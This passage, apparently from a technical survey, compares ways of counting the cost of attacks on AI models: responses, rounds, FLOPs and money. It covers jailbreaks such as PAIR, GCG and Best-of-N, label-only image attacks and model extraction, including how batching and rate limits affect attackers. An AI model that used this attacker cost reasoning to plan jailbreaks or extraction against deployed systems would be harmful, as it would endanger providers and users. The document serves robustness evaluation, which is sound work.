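No conversion formula can replace measuring success at several budgets. If a developer publishes success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, readers can compare its model with one tested at any of those budgets.

### Responses, tokens or whole attempts?

For single prompts to a chat model, the strongest case is for counting each response as one query. Each response is a separate chance to succeed, and both the attacker and the provider can count responses. The main weakness of this unit is that responses vary in length. *Fair ASR* let ordinary models write up to 1,024 tokens per call and reasoning models up to 3,072. A prompt can also ask for ten different answers in one response, which gives the attacker close to ten tries but counts as one query.

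Counting tokens would close that loophole, and it matches how providers charge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, lists prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million returned. But the number of tokens is a poor guide to how many chances an attacker has had. If a well-defended model refuses in 20 tokens and a weak one complies in 500, a hundred failures against the first return fewer tokens than five successes against the second. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

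Conversations distort the token count further, because each request repeats all the earlier messages and replies. With messages of 200 tokens and replies of 300, ten separate exchanges take 5,000 tokens. A single conversation of ten turns takes 27,500, although the model still writes only ten replies of 300 tokens. The model does read more text in the conversation, but most of that text is repeated and gives the attacker no new information.

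*Fair ASR*'s rule could be extended to conversations fairly simply by counting every reply as one target call, including replies the attacker discards. Counting the tries in a conversation is harder. If the first nine turns only prepare for the tenth, the attacker has made ten target calls but only one try at the goal. A study of conversations would therefore need to report both target calls and tries.

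For agents, counting whole attempts is more useful than counting responses. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page wants to know how often an agent that reads it will obey, and mostly can't control how many model calls the agent makes. But attempts are comparable only within the same set of scenarios, because an attempt can be any length. A test that lets an agent work for 100 steps gives a hidden instruction more chances to take effect than one that stops after five, yet both count as one attempt. Reporting the typical number of calls to the target model per attempt would show this difference.

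## Do queries sent together cost as much as queries sent one after another?

An attacker who sends 100 queries at once gets the answers sooner than one who sends them one at a time, but can't use the first answer to choose the second query. The cost of an attack therefore has two parts, the total number of queries and the number of rounds. A round is a set of queries that the attacker sends together, before seeing any answers. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, require only that no query in a round depend on the answer to another in the same round. By that definition, 100 queries written in advance are one round even if a program sends them one by one.

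### Ten queries or 999

Label-only attacks often have to find where the label changes on the line between two images. Suppose an attacker divides that line into 1,000 segments and knows that the label changes from right to wrong in one of them. A query at the border between two segments shows whether the change comes before or after that point.

Binary search takes 10 queries, and the attacker has to see each answer before choosing the next point. The attacker could instead query all 999 borders at once and wait only once. Sending a few queries at a time would take fewer rounds than binary search and fewer queries than testing every border.

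| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 |

If the attacker spaces m queries evenly across the remaining stretch, the queries divide it into m + 1 parts, and the answers show which part contains the change. The next round divides that part in the same way, so r rounds can separate (m + 1)^r positions. Three rounds of nine queries can separate 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 positions, and two rounds of 31 queries can separate 32 × 32 = 1,024.

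No other choice of points does better. In general, m yes-or-no answers can form 2^m patterns, but here only m + 1 are possible, because every point before the change gets the right label and every point after it gets a wrong one. Of the 999 answers in the one-round search, only the last right label and the first wrong one matter.

Attackers can sometimes send queries together without wasting any. If an interface let the attacker ask for each binary digit of the segment's number, ten queries would find the segment in a single round.

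### Which attacks have to wait

Gradient estimation is easy to batch. In the 2018 attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, each estimate took 50 queries, none of which depended on the others. The label-only attack replaced each score with 50 labels, so each estimate took 2,500 queries, which an attacker could also send together. Dividing the published median query counts by these batch sizes gives a rough number of sequential rounds.

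| What the attacker saw | Median queries | Queries per estimate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 11,550 | 50 | 231 |
| The top class and its score | 49,624 | 50 | about 990 |
| The top class only | about 2,700,000 | 2,500 | about 1,080 |

The label-only attack took 234 times as many queries as the attack with full scores, but only about five times as many rounds. It needed hardly any more rounds than the attack that saw the top score, because averaging labels takes many queries but no extra waiting. These figures leave out the queries that the label-only and top-score attacks send after each step to check whether the target class is still on top. If the attacker waits for those answers, the number of rounds in both attacks at least doubles.

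An attacker using binary search has to wait for each answer before sending the next query, and so does one using a random search that tests one change at a time and builds on the changes that help. A random search can also test changes in batches, which takes fewer rounds but more queries. Suppose 1 in 20 candidate changes helps. Testing them one at a time, the attacker needs an average of 20 queries and 20 rounds to find a helpful one. A batch of 20 contains at least one helpful change 64% of the time, so an attacker sending batches of that size needs an average of about 31 queries but only 1.6 rounds. If half the candidates help, the same batch uses 20 queries to find a helpful change, when testing one at a time would take an average of two.

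Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) measured this trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. Their score-based attack trains a small network on the answers so far to predict which changes will fool the classifier. They attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images, three times each, with different batch sizes.

| Batch size | Average rounds | Approximate total queries |
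|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 107 |
| 8 | 24 | 192 |
| 64 | 13 | 832 |

Increasing the batch size from 1 to 8 images cut the number of rounds by more than three-quarters while using less than twice as many queries. Increasing it from 8 to 64 roughly halved the number of rounds again but used more than four times as many queries.

Jailbreaks also differ in whether their queries can be sent together. PAIR needs the model's refusal before it can reword the request, while Best-of-N could send all its variations at once. In the *Fair ASR* tests, doing so would have raised Best-of-N's average from 42.5 calls per HarmBench request to the full 100, because it could no longer stop at the first success.

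### When bigger batches stop helping

Bigger batches shorten the threshold search because there is only one line to search. An image with 268,203 color values, however, can change in that many independent ways. For some problems with so many dimensions, mathematicians have proved that even enormous batches save almost no rounds.

Sending many queries together does not always reduce the number of rounds needed by much. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues showed this in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019) for the task of getting close to the lowest point of an unknown convex function inside a ball of radius 1, when the function's slope is at most 1. Gradient descent, which moves downhill using one gradient query per round, gets within ε of the minimum in about 1/ε² rounds. They proved that no algorithm does significantly better during roughly the first √d rounds,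 where d is the number of dimensions, even if it sends d² or d¹⁰ queries in every round. Arkadi Nemirovski began this work in 1994, and Balkanski and Singer proved a similar result for ordinary straight-line distance in 2018, which the 2019 paper strengthened.

Their proof builds on a function of Nemirovski's that hides N directions, chosen at random and perpendicular to each other. The function's value at a point x is the largest of N terms, of which the i-th is

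vᵢ·x − iγ

Here vᵢ·x measures how far x lies in direction i, and γ is a small handicap. An algorithm has to move backward along all N directions to get near the minimum, so it must discover every one. But the answer to a query depends on the largest term, so each query reveals only one direction.

In a high-dimensional space, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it. So vᵢ·x is close to zero for every undiscovered direction, and the undiscovered direction with the smallest handicap has the largest term. A million queries in the same round therefore reveal at most one new direction, which a single query could have found.

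The handicaps grow with the number of directions, which limits this argument to about the cube root of d rounds. Bubeck and colleagues raised the limit to √d rounds by adding a second function, which they call a wall. The wall makes most queries far from the center uninformative, so smaller handicaps are enough.

Large batches help once a method runs for more than √d rounds, where d is the number of dimensions. In a million dimensions, gradient descent takes about a million rounds to get within 0.001 of the minimum. A parallel method by Bubeck and colleagues would take about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, but would send around 10¹⁶ queries in total. They conjecture that no method needs substantially fewer rounds.

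These results depend on the number of dimensions and the maximum batch size. An attacker who could send exponentially many queries at once would cover the whole space with a grid. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) reports both outcomes for functions that may curve downward, but only to a limited degree. In one dimension, P queries per round reduce the number of rounds by a factor proportional to log(P + 1), as in the threshold search. In enough dimensions, batches of any polynomial size give no real improvement.

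*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) extended the limit to smooth convex functions, which have no kinks, and to other ways of measuring distance. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar limit for finding a point where a smooth function is nearly flat. The function need not be convex, which makes this result closer to the case of neural networks. In high dimensions, batches gave no speedup over gradient descent, but in a small, fixed number of dimensions, a constant number of large batches was enough.

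Some smooth convex problems need few rounds. Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied noisy scores and mention black-box attacks as an application. For strongly convex functions with limited curvature, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, because a large batch of queries can average away much of the noise. But sending every query in a single round works badly. In 100 dimensions, under one of their smoothness assumptions, the worst-case error of a one-round method falls, at best, at a rate where halving it takes about 95 million times as many queries.

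Sending 50 probes together can still be useful. Diakonikolas and Guzmán point out that parallel queries are very useful for learning about a function near one point, such as its gradient there. The difficulty is in exploring many distant points at once. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient in one round by querying points close to the current image. Kerger's theorem requires roughly one million score queries in 1,000 dimensions. These could therefore fit into about 1,000 rounds of 1,000 queries, which is about as many rounds as an attacker with gradients would need.

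The theorems are of little help in estimating how many rounds a particular attack needs. For the image with 268,203 color values, √d is about 518, but the constants and logarithms in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem limit it to about the first five rounds. Their theorem and Kerger's also describe the worst case, not a typical attack. The diminishing returns that Krone and colleagues measured are a better guide for attacks like theirs.

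### How to count a batch

Krone and colleagues describe batching as a way to query the model fewer times. If each batch counts as one query, their attack improves from 107 queries to 13, but the classifier processes about 832 images instead of 107. Kerger instead counts every evaluation in a batch, as *Fair ASR* does with responses that arrive together. That rule keeps totals comparable between attacks with different batch sizes, as long as papers report the number of rounds separately.

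Under the same rule, a run of GCG counts as 256,000 queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) multiplies 500 steps by the 512 candidate prompts tested in each. This leaves out one further query per step. An attacker can send all 512 candidates in a step together, so the attack takes about 500 rounds.

Several replies to one prompt also count as several queries in one round, though the attacker can't vary the input. The 9,900 samples in the earlier estimate of a token's probability therefore take one round, as does a single query that returns the log-probability. This is true even if the model returns only one reply per request, because the attacker can send all the requests without waiting for replies.

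Queries can also serve more than one target. *From Head to Tail* (2025) compares model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct images like those a model was trained on. One existing attack, Mirror, uses 100,000 queries for a first step shared across targets and 20,000 more for each target. Another, RLBMI, has no shared step but uses 80,000 queries per target.

| Targets | Mirror | RLBMI |
|---|---|---|
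| 1 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| 50 | 1,100,000 | 4,000,000 |

RLBMI needs fewer queries than Mirror for one target, but Mirror needs fewer for two or more. If a shared step takes S queries and each target takes another P, the average per target for n targets is P + S/n. A published average is therefore hard to interpret without n. The same is true of the stored logits, which one attacker could prepare and share.

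Sharing answers is different from running separate attacks side by side. A laboratory can attack 1,000 images at once by sending one query per image in each round. This makes fuller use of the computer, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries or rounds that any one image needs. As Krone and colleagues note, a real attacker may care about only a few images.

### Rate limits, quotas and deadlines

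Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints*, note that the number of rounds determines elapsed time on a parallel system, while the number of queries determines the total cost of sampling. If each answer takes half a second, 10,000 queries sent one at a time take about 83 minutes. In 100 rounds of 100, they take about 50 seconds, provided the service accepts 100 queries at once and answers them as quickly as one. For the 256,000 queries of GCG, the difference is between about 36 hours and four minutes, not counting the attacker's own computation.

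A rate limit can remove this advantage. If an attack sends N queries in R rounds, each round takes t seconds, and the provider allows L queries per second, the elapsed time is roughly the larger of R × t and N/L. Suppose each round takes half a second. With a limit of 60 queries a minute, 10,000 queries take about 167 minutes whether or not the attacker batches them. With a limit of 1,000 a minute, batched queries take 10 minutes, while queries sent one at a time take 83 because the attacker can send only 120 a minute.

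For the threshold search, the fastest option without a limit becomes the slowest with one.

| Search | Time with no rate limit | Time at one query per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds of 1 | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 rounds of 9 | 1.5 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 2 rounds of 31 | 1 second | 62 seconds |
| 1 round of 999 | 0.5 seconds | about 17 minutes |

When a rate limit is what slows an attack down, the total number of queries matters more than the number of rounds, assuming the provider counts inputs. If it counts requests instead and accepts 64 images in each, an attacker can send 64 times as many images under the same limit.

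Under a fixed quota, only the total number of queries matters, because waiting doesn't use up the quota. Fees also depend mostly on the total, apart from any discount for batches. Under a deadline, the number of rounds matters first, provided the service can handle the batches. An attacker with 1.5 seconds and no rate limit has time for three rounds and needs at least 27 queries. If the attacker also had a quota of 50 queries, the three-round search would be the only one in the table that fits both limits.

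## Should queries be converted into compute?

Neither the number of queries nor the number of rounds shows how much computation an attack takes. A prompt to a model with half a billion parameters counts the same as a prompt to one with 70 billion, and work the attacker does on other models isn't counted. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and a teraFLOP (TFLOP) is a trillion of them.

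The main advantage of converting queries into compute is that it puts different parts of an attack on a single scale. The target's replies, the prompts an attacker model writes, a judge's verdicts and gradient calculations all take FLOPs, so a researcher can add them up. The total also doesn't depend on the hardware, because a faster chip finishes sooner but performs the same operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare this measure to the "work factor" in traditional security, the amount of computation needed to break a system.

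### From tokens to FLOPs

A language model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition for every token it processes. Processing L tokens, called a forward pass, therefore takes about 2NL FLOPs for a model with N parameters. The backward pass that computes a gradient takes about twice as many, or 4NL.

Ehghaghi and colleagues studied PAIR, GCG and JailBroken, which wraps the request in one ready-made template after another. Their version of GCG uses a gradient to find promising replacements for the tokens it adds to the request and tests 128 candidate prompts at each step.

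Suppose the target has 7 billion parameters, the prompt has 100 tokens and the reply has 200. The target processes 300 tokens, which takes 2 × 7 billion × 300 FLOPs, or 4.2 TFLOPs. A judge with 8 billion parameters, the size used in the study, reads those 300 tokens plus about 300 tokens of instructions, which takes 9.6 TFLOPs. In PAIR, suppose the attacker model also has 7 billion parameters and processes 600 tokens. In GCG, evaluating the 128 candidates takes 179.2 TFLOPs, and computing the gradient and generating the reply take 4.2 TFLOPs each.

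| One step of | Target | Attacker model | Judge | Total TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 4.2 | 0 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| PAIR | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| GCG | 187.6 | 0 | 9.6 | 197.2 |

Each row ends with one new reply from the target, so all three count as one step, but the GCG step uses 14 times as many FLOPs as the JailBroken step.

The judge accounts for 70% of the compute in the JailBroken step. If the target had half a billion parameters, the judge's share would be 97%. When an attack uses little compute, the measured total can therefore depend more on the researchers' choice of judge than on the model under attack.

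### Three attacks on ten models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. They attacked one model, Qwen3-8B, only with prompts developed on another model. Each attack had up to ten steps per request and stopped at the first success. They repeated the tests with ten random seeds, then plotted the share of successful requests against the computation used so far. One summary of each curve is the number of TFLOPs at which it reaches 50%.

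The choice of unit can change which attack looks best. Against Tulu3-DPO, a version of Tulu 3 trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, PAIR succeeded on 75% of HarmBench requests within ten steps and JailBroken on 67%. But PAIR took 79.9 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate, while JailBroken took 40.9 and GCG took 521.2. An attacker with little computing power would probably choose JailBroken, even though PAIR eventually succeeds more often.

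The change of unit may not explain all of this reversal, because the success rates were measured at the end of the curves and the TFLOPs at 50% success. Based on the compute per step estimated above, JailBroken reached 50% after roughly three steps and PAIR after three and a half, so JailBroken may have been slightly ahead in steps too at that point. On JailbreakBench, PAIR and JailBroken had nearly equal success rates after ten steps (74% and 73%), but PAIR used more than twice as much compute to reach 50%.

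*Escaping Alignment* (2026) provides a cleaner example of the unit changing the best choice. An attacker using Best-of-N can send a new variation of the prompt each time or collect several replies to the same variation. If every reply counts the same, a new variation each time is best. But extra replies to the same variation take fewer FLOPs, because the model can reuse its stored results from reading the prompt. If reading the prompt takes as much compute as writing a reply, 40 replies to 40 variations take 80 units of compute, while four replies to each of ten variations take 50. A formula fitted to the paper's measurements then gives a best number of about four replies per variation, or about nine if reading takes four times as much compute as writing.

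For a single attack on a single model, converting queries into compute adds little, because each step takes roughly the same computation. For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that JailBroken needed about five times as many FLOPs for some categories of harmful request as for others on the same model. Counting steps would probably have shown much the same pattern.

Small differences in FLOPs should also be interpreted with caution. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 58% of requests against both Tulu3-DPO and a later version with further reinforcement learning. It needed 482.9 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on the first model and 494.1 on the second. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret this increase as a notably higher barrier, but it is smaller than the margin of error on each figure, which is more than 20 TFLOPs.

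### A step that costs more than the attack

Some of the absolute figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. Tulu 3 has 8 billion parameters, so one GCG step with 128 candidates of 100 tokens each and one backward pass should take about 208 TFLOPs. But the reported compute for reaching 50% with GCG on the base model, before any safety training, is 59.3 TFLOPs, less than a third of what one step should take.

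The candidates may have been shorter. At 28 tokens each, one step would take about 59 TFLOPs, but that leaves little room for a request and the added string, which starts as 20 exclamation marks. Alternatively, many requests may have succeeded before any optimization. The published procedure judges the starting prompt first, and a base model may well answer it. Those successes would require only generating a reply and judging it, so including them could bring the average compute below that of a full step. Either explanation is plausible, but the numbers as they stand are inconsistent.

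If the reported figures understate the cost of a GCG step, correcting them would affect the absolute costs more than the order of the attacks, because GCG is already behind PAIR and JailBroken and would fall further behind.

### Larger targets cost more by definition

A FLOP count rises with the size of the target even if the larger model is no harder to fool. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needed about 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion version, while JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much. They conclude that a larger model offers strong protection against GCG but little against templates.

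Much of that contrast could come from measuring compute rather than steps. In the worked example, moving from half a billion to 7 billion parameters makes a GCG step take 8.6 times as much compute, because nearly all the computation runs on the target. A JailBroken step takes only 1.4 times as much, because the judge stays the same size. Dividing the reported increases by these factors leaves a factor of about 2.3 for GCG and 2 for JailBroken, so the number of steps may have grown by similar amounts. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that size helps more against GCG. They fell from 99% to 73% for GCG, but only from 99% to 94% for JailBroken.

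Defenses can raise the FLOP count in the same way. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested a filter that blocks prompts containing unusual combinations of tokens. They based it on a table of how often pairs of tokens occur together, which takes little compute to consult. One reason was that if attackers had to run a language model to check every candidate prompt, the defense might look strong only because attacking it took a lot of compute.

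### Compute studies that disagree

Boreiko and colleagues also counted FLOPs, including those of the target and judge, for five attacks on ten open models. Attacks that optimized the prompt token by token did better than attacks in which a language model wrote it. The most successful attack, PRS, makes random changes to a string of tokens and keeps those that help. Without the filter, it succeeded on an average of 89% of requests, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. It also did best when the attacks were compared by computation.

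Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They compared four types of attack on a common FLOP scale and found that prompt-based attacks tended to use compute more efficiently than optimization-based ones.

The selection of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. PRS starts from a template and a string of tokens prepared in advance, and the FLOP count leaves out that preparation. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a list of finished jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. They argue that ready-made material has limited value because developers are likely to patch it. That may be true, but the material still helps anyone who uses it before they do. JailBroken has the same advantage in *Risk Under Pressure*, since people devised its templates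 in advance too.

An attack's settings also affect its place in the ranking. Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG for up to 500 steps of 512 candidates each, 200 times as many candidates as ten steps of 128. For PAIR, they used Mixtral 8x7B as both the attacker and the judge. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token, so using the full 47 billion in the formula would overstate its computation by a factor of 3.6.

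### When local steps count as queries

GCG needs the target's weights, so the attacker runs it on a local copy of the model, where nobody bills, limits or logs the queries. Researchers still often count its queries to compare it with black-box attacks. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that PAIR found jailbreaks in several dozen queries and that GCG needed orders of magnitude more. GCG could run only on Llama-2 and Vicuna, whose weights were available, while PAIR could also query closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

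The total also depends on the counting rule. The GCG run takes 256,000 queries if every candidate counts, 500 if every step counts, and one if only the finished prompt sent to a deployed model counts. The first two rules leave out what the attacker learns from the gradient. For a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one gradient contains two million numbers, one for each possible token in each position. An attacker who could see only scores might need a great many queries to estimate those numbers.

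Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count each GCG step as one call to the target. They prefer calls to FLOPs because every call gives a deployed system another chance to detect the attack. Their metric gives each successful attack a score of

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the attack may make. A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. A failure scores 0.

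On three open models, this metric lowered GCG's success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and PAIR's by 3.4 to 12. Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's larger reductions reflect a higher cost per step. However, PAIR's scores are always exactly 80% of its success rates (60% became 48%, for example), so every success received the maximum penalty. PAIR ran for its full 20 steps, and Menon and Cheng counted them all. GCG also ran for its full 250 steps, but they counted only those up to the step that produced its best string.

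The penalty depends on how much of its own budget an attack has used, so PAIR's last call out of 20 incurs the same penalty as GCG's last call out of 250. The detection argument also applies poorly to GCG, because its calls go to a copy of the model that no provider monitors.

### Equal compute, unequal exposure

*Fair ASR* raises two objections to adding everything up in FLOPs, besides the difficulty of estimating a closed model's computation. The resources are not interchangeable, and two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the target's provider.

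The paper's call counts for 60% success on the smallest Llama model illustrate this. ReNeLLM made one target call and an average of 17.5 attacker calls per request. PAIR could make up to 13 target calls per request but stopped at the first success. It writes one prompt per target call, so its average of 7.1 attacker calls implies about 7.1 target calls. The target had 8 billion parameters and the attacker model about 7 billion. If each call processed 500 tokens, the attacks would have used the following amounts of compute, excluding judges and filters.

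| Attack | Attacker model, TFLOPs | Target, TFLOPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 122.5 | 8 | 130.5 |
| PAIR | 49.7 | 56.8 | 106.5 |

ReNeLLM's total is less than 25% higher than PAIR's, but the target's provider would receive about seven times as many calls from PAIR as from ReNeLLM.

When the target runs behind an interface, its provider performs the computation in the "Target" column. The attacker pays whatever the provider charges, which may have little to do with the number of FLOPs. The attacker's own computer would then do more than twice as much computation for ReNeLLM as for PAIR, a much larger difference than between the totals.

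The ranking by total FLOPs also depends on the size of the target. If each attack still needed the same number of calls, PAIR would use 57 TFLOPs and ReNeLLM 124 against a model with 1 billion parameters, but PAIR would use 760 and ReNeLLM 223 against one with 100 billion. An outsider who doesn't know the size of a closed model therefore can't tell which attack uses less computation.

These objections apply to combining target calls and attacker compute into one total. For a closed model, researchers can still calculate the FLOPs that the attacker performs and report them next to the number of target calls. A combined total is more useful when the attacker runs every model, such as when a tester attacks an open-weight model on a single machine.

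### Work done before the first query

The attacker's own computation needs a separate figure, most clearly in transfer attacks, where the attacker optimizes on a surrogate model and may send the target only the finished input. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the resulting prompts succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The optimization takes about one-sixteenth as much computation on the surrogate as the same steps would on the target.

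An attacker who sends only the final prompt makes one query per request, whether the optimization took one step or ten. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then leveled off, so Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that more computation would not help. But ten steps is only a fiftieth of a standard GCG run, and a longer run might have done better.

Suya and colleagues found that the amount of local computation greatly affects how often transfer attacks on image classifiers succeed. Researchers usually compare such attacks after a fixed number of iterations, often 40 when the goal is a particular wrong label. One attack, MIDI-FGSM, succeeded on under 20% of images at that point but on nearly 80% when it ran longer. The longer run still took less time than 40 iterations of another attack, Admix-FGSM. The number of queries was the same throughout, because these attacks use no feedback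 from the target before submitting the final image.

Measuring time instead of iterations also reversed the ranking of two attacks. After equal numbers of iterations, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than an attack called SMI-FGSM. But it ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images. Suya and colleagues argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop after a fixed number of iterations and would prefer whichever attack succeeds most often in the time available.

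The surrogate is a poor guide to when to stop the attack. In the reported tests, the attack fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while success against the target kept rising for much longer. An attacker who could make a few queries to the target might therefore save a lot of local computation.

Running time can also reverse the ranking of attacks that query the target. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, RayS and BayesOpt. BayesOpt succeeded more often when both used the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded more often when both ran for the same time. BayesOpt chooses each query with a statistical model of all the earlier answers, which requires a table comparing every earlier query with every other. The table has a million entries after 1,000 queries and would have 100 million after 10,000. An attacker who pays for each query might choose BayesOpt,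 while one with unlimited access to the target would probably choose RayS.

Running time has the disadvantage of depending on the computer. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on the same machine to keep their measurements comparable, but another laboratory with a different graphics card would get different times. FLOPs avoid this problem, although they don't show how long an attack takes. A model can process 128 candidate prompts side by side but has to write a reply one token at a time, so processing the candidates may take more FLOPs but less time than writing the reply. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such differences, along with limits on how fast a computer can move data in and out of memory.

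Both measures also depend on where the researcher starts counting. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports the average time its attack takes to generate a jailbreak prompt over 100 requests, using a local copy of Llama 2. The figure excludes one-time preparation, although the method involves merging models and training a small classifier. An attacker with only one request could spend longer on that preparation than on generating the prompt.

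## Should queries be converted into money?

A total in money can combine the fees for querying a closed model with everything else the attacker spends, including people's time, which FLOPs leave out. The sum is roughly

spending = tokens sent × input price + tokens returned × output price + local computing + accounts + labor

Suppose an attack sends 2 million tokens to Claude Fable 5.2 and gets 1 million back. At Anthropic's prices of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million returned, the fees come to $56. If the attacker also rents a graphics card for three hours at $2 an hour, opens two accounts at $10 each and works for four hours at $50 an hour, the total is $282. The last three prices are invented, but in this example the provider's fees are about a fifth of the total. Most published dollar figures for attacks cover only those fees.

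### Why a request has no fixed price

Clarifai charged the same fee for every picture in 2018, so converting queries into dollars was simple and did not change the ratios between attacks. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the median attacks of Ilyas and colleagues would have cost about $28 with full scores, $119 with the top score and $6,480 with labels only.

Providers of language models charge by the token, and requests vary greatly in length. On Fable 5.2, a 100-token question that gets a 20-token refusal costs $0.0016. A 50,000-token prompt that gets a 2,000-token reply costs $0.48, or 300 times as much, although each is one request. The price per token can also depend on the length of the request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, every token in a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens costs twice the usual input rate. Sending 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.72, while sending 273,000 costs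 $5.46.

Converting queries into money reduces one distortion in token counts. In the earlier example, a conversation of ten turns took 27,500 tokens, while ten separate exchanges took 5,000. The extra tokens are all repeated input, which is cheaper than output. At Fable 5.2's prices, the conversation costs about $0.32 and the separate exchanges about $0.14, so a 5.5-fold difference in tokens becomes a 2.3-fold difference in money.

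### Token cost and query cost

Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of their attack on OpenAI's models in two ways. Token cost is the number of tokens the attacker sends and receives, which determines the bill. Query cost is the number of queries, which determines how long the attack takes when the provider limits the query rate.

The number of queries and the number of tokens can change by very different amounts. The attack makes the model write m tokens per query and reads four logits at each token (an earlier section explains how), so each logit takes 1/(4m) queries and (1 + m)/(4m) tokens. In practice, gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query, and the last column includes them.

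| Tokens written per query (m) | Queries per logit | Tokens per logit | Tokens per logit, with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.45 |

Going from one token to ten cuts the number of queries by 90% but the number of tokens by only 45%. With the overhead included, the number of tokens falls by 80%, because fewer queries carry the overhead. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do on Fable 5.2, the bill without overhead falls by only 15%. Longer queries would therefore greatly help an attacker limited by a rate limit, but might make little difference to one limited by money.

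The dollar costs of the actual attacks also bear little relation to the query counts. Finding the length of the internal list of numbers in OpenAI's ada model cost about $1 and took fewer than 2 million queries. For gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the same task cost about $800 and took fewer than 40 million. The second attack cost about 800 times as much, though the upper bound on its queries was only 20 times as high.

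These query figures are upper bounds, so dividing the cost by them gives only a minimum for the average price of a query. That minimum is $0.50 per million queries for ada and $20 per million for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. The attacks on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct have the same bound of 40 million queries, but the first cost $800 and the second $200. The fourfold difference could come from the number of queries, the tokens in each or the price per token.

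### Expected cost per success

A cheap attempt is not much use if it nearly always fails. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is

c / p

An attack that costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs $2 per success. One that costs $0.50 and succeeds 40% of the time costs $1.25. The second is cheaper per success, although each attempt costs 25 times as much.

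These are averages, and an unlucky attacker pays more. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the first attack needs 299 attempts, or $5.98, and the second needs six, or $3. But an attacker with only $0.40 can't afford even one attempt at the second attack and can try the first one 20 times, with an 18% chance of success.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends this measure for tests in which an AI model tries to hack a computer system. The model is the attacker rather than the target, but the arithmetic is the same. Irregular, which runs such tests, divides the total cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. In one test, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that a low success rate sounds reassuring even when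 many attackers could afford to keep trying.

The expected cost depends on when the tester gives up on a run. In the second test, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs continued to the limit. If every success had come before its run had cost $15, stopping all runs at $15 would have reduced the expected cost from $965 to about $353.

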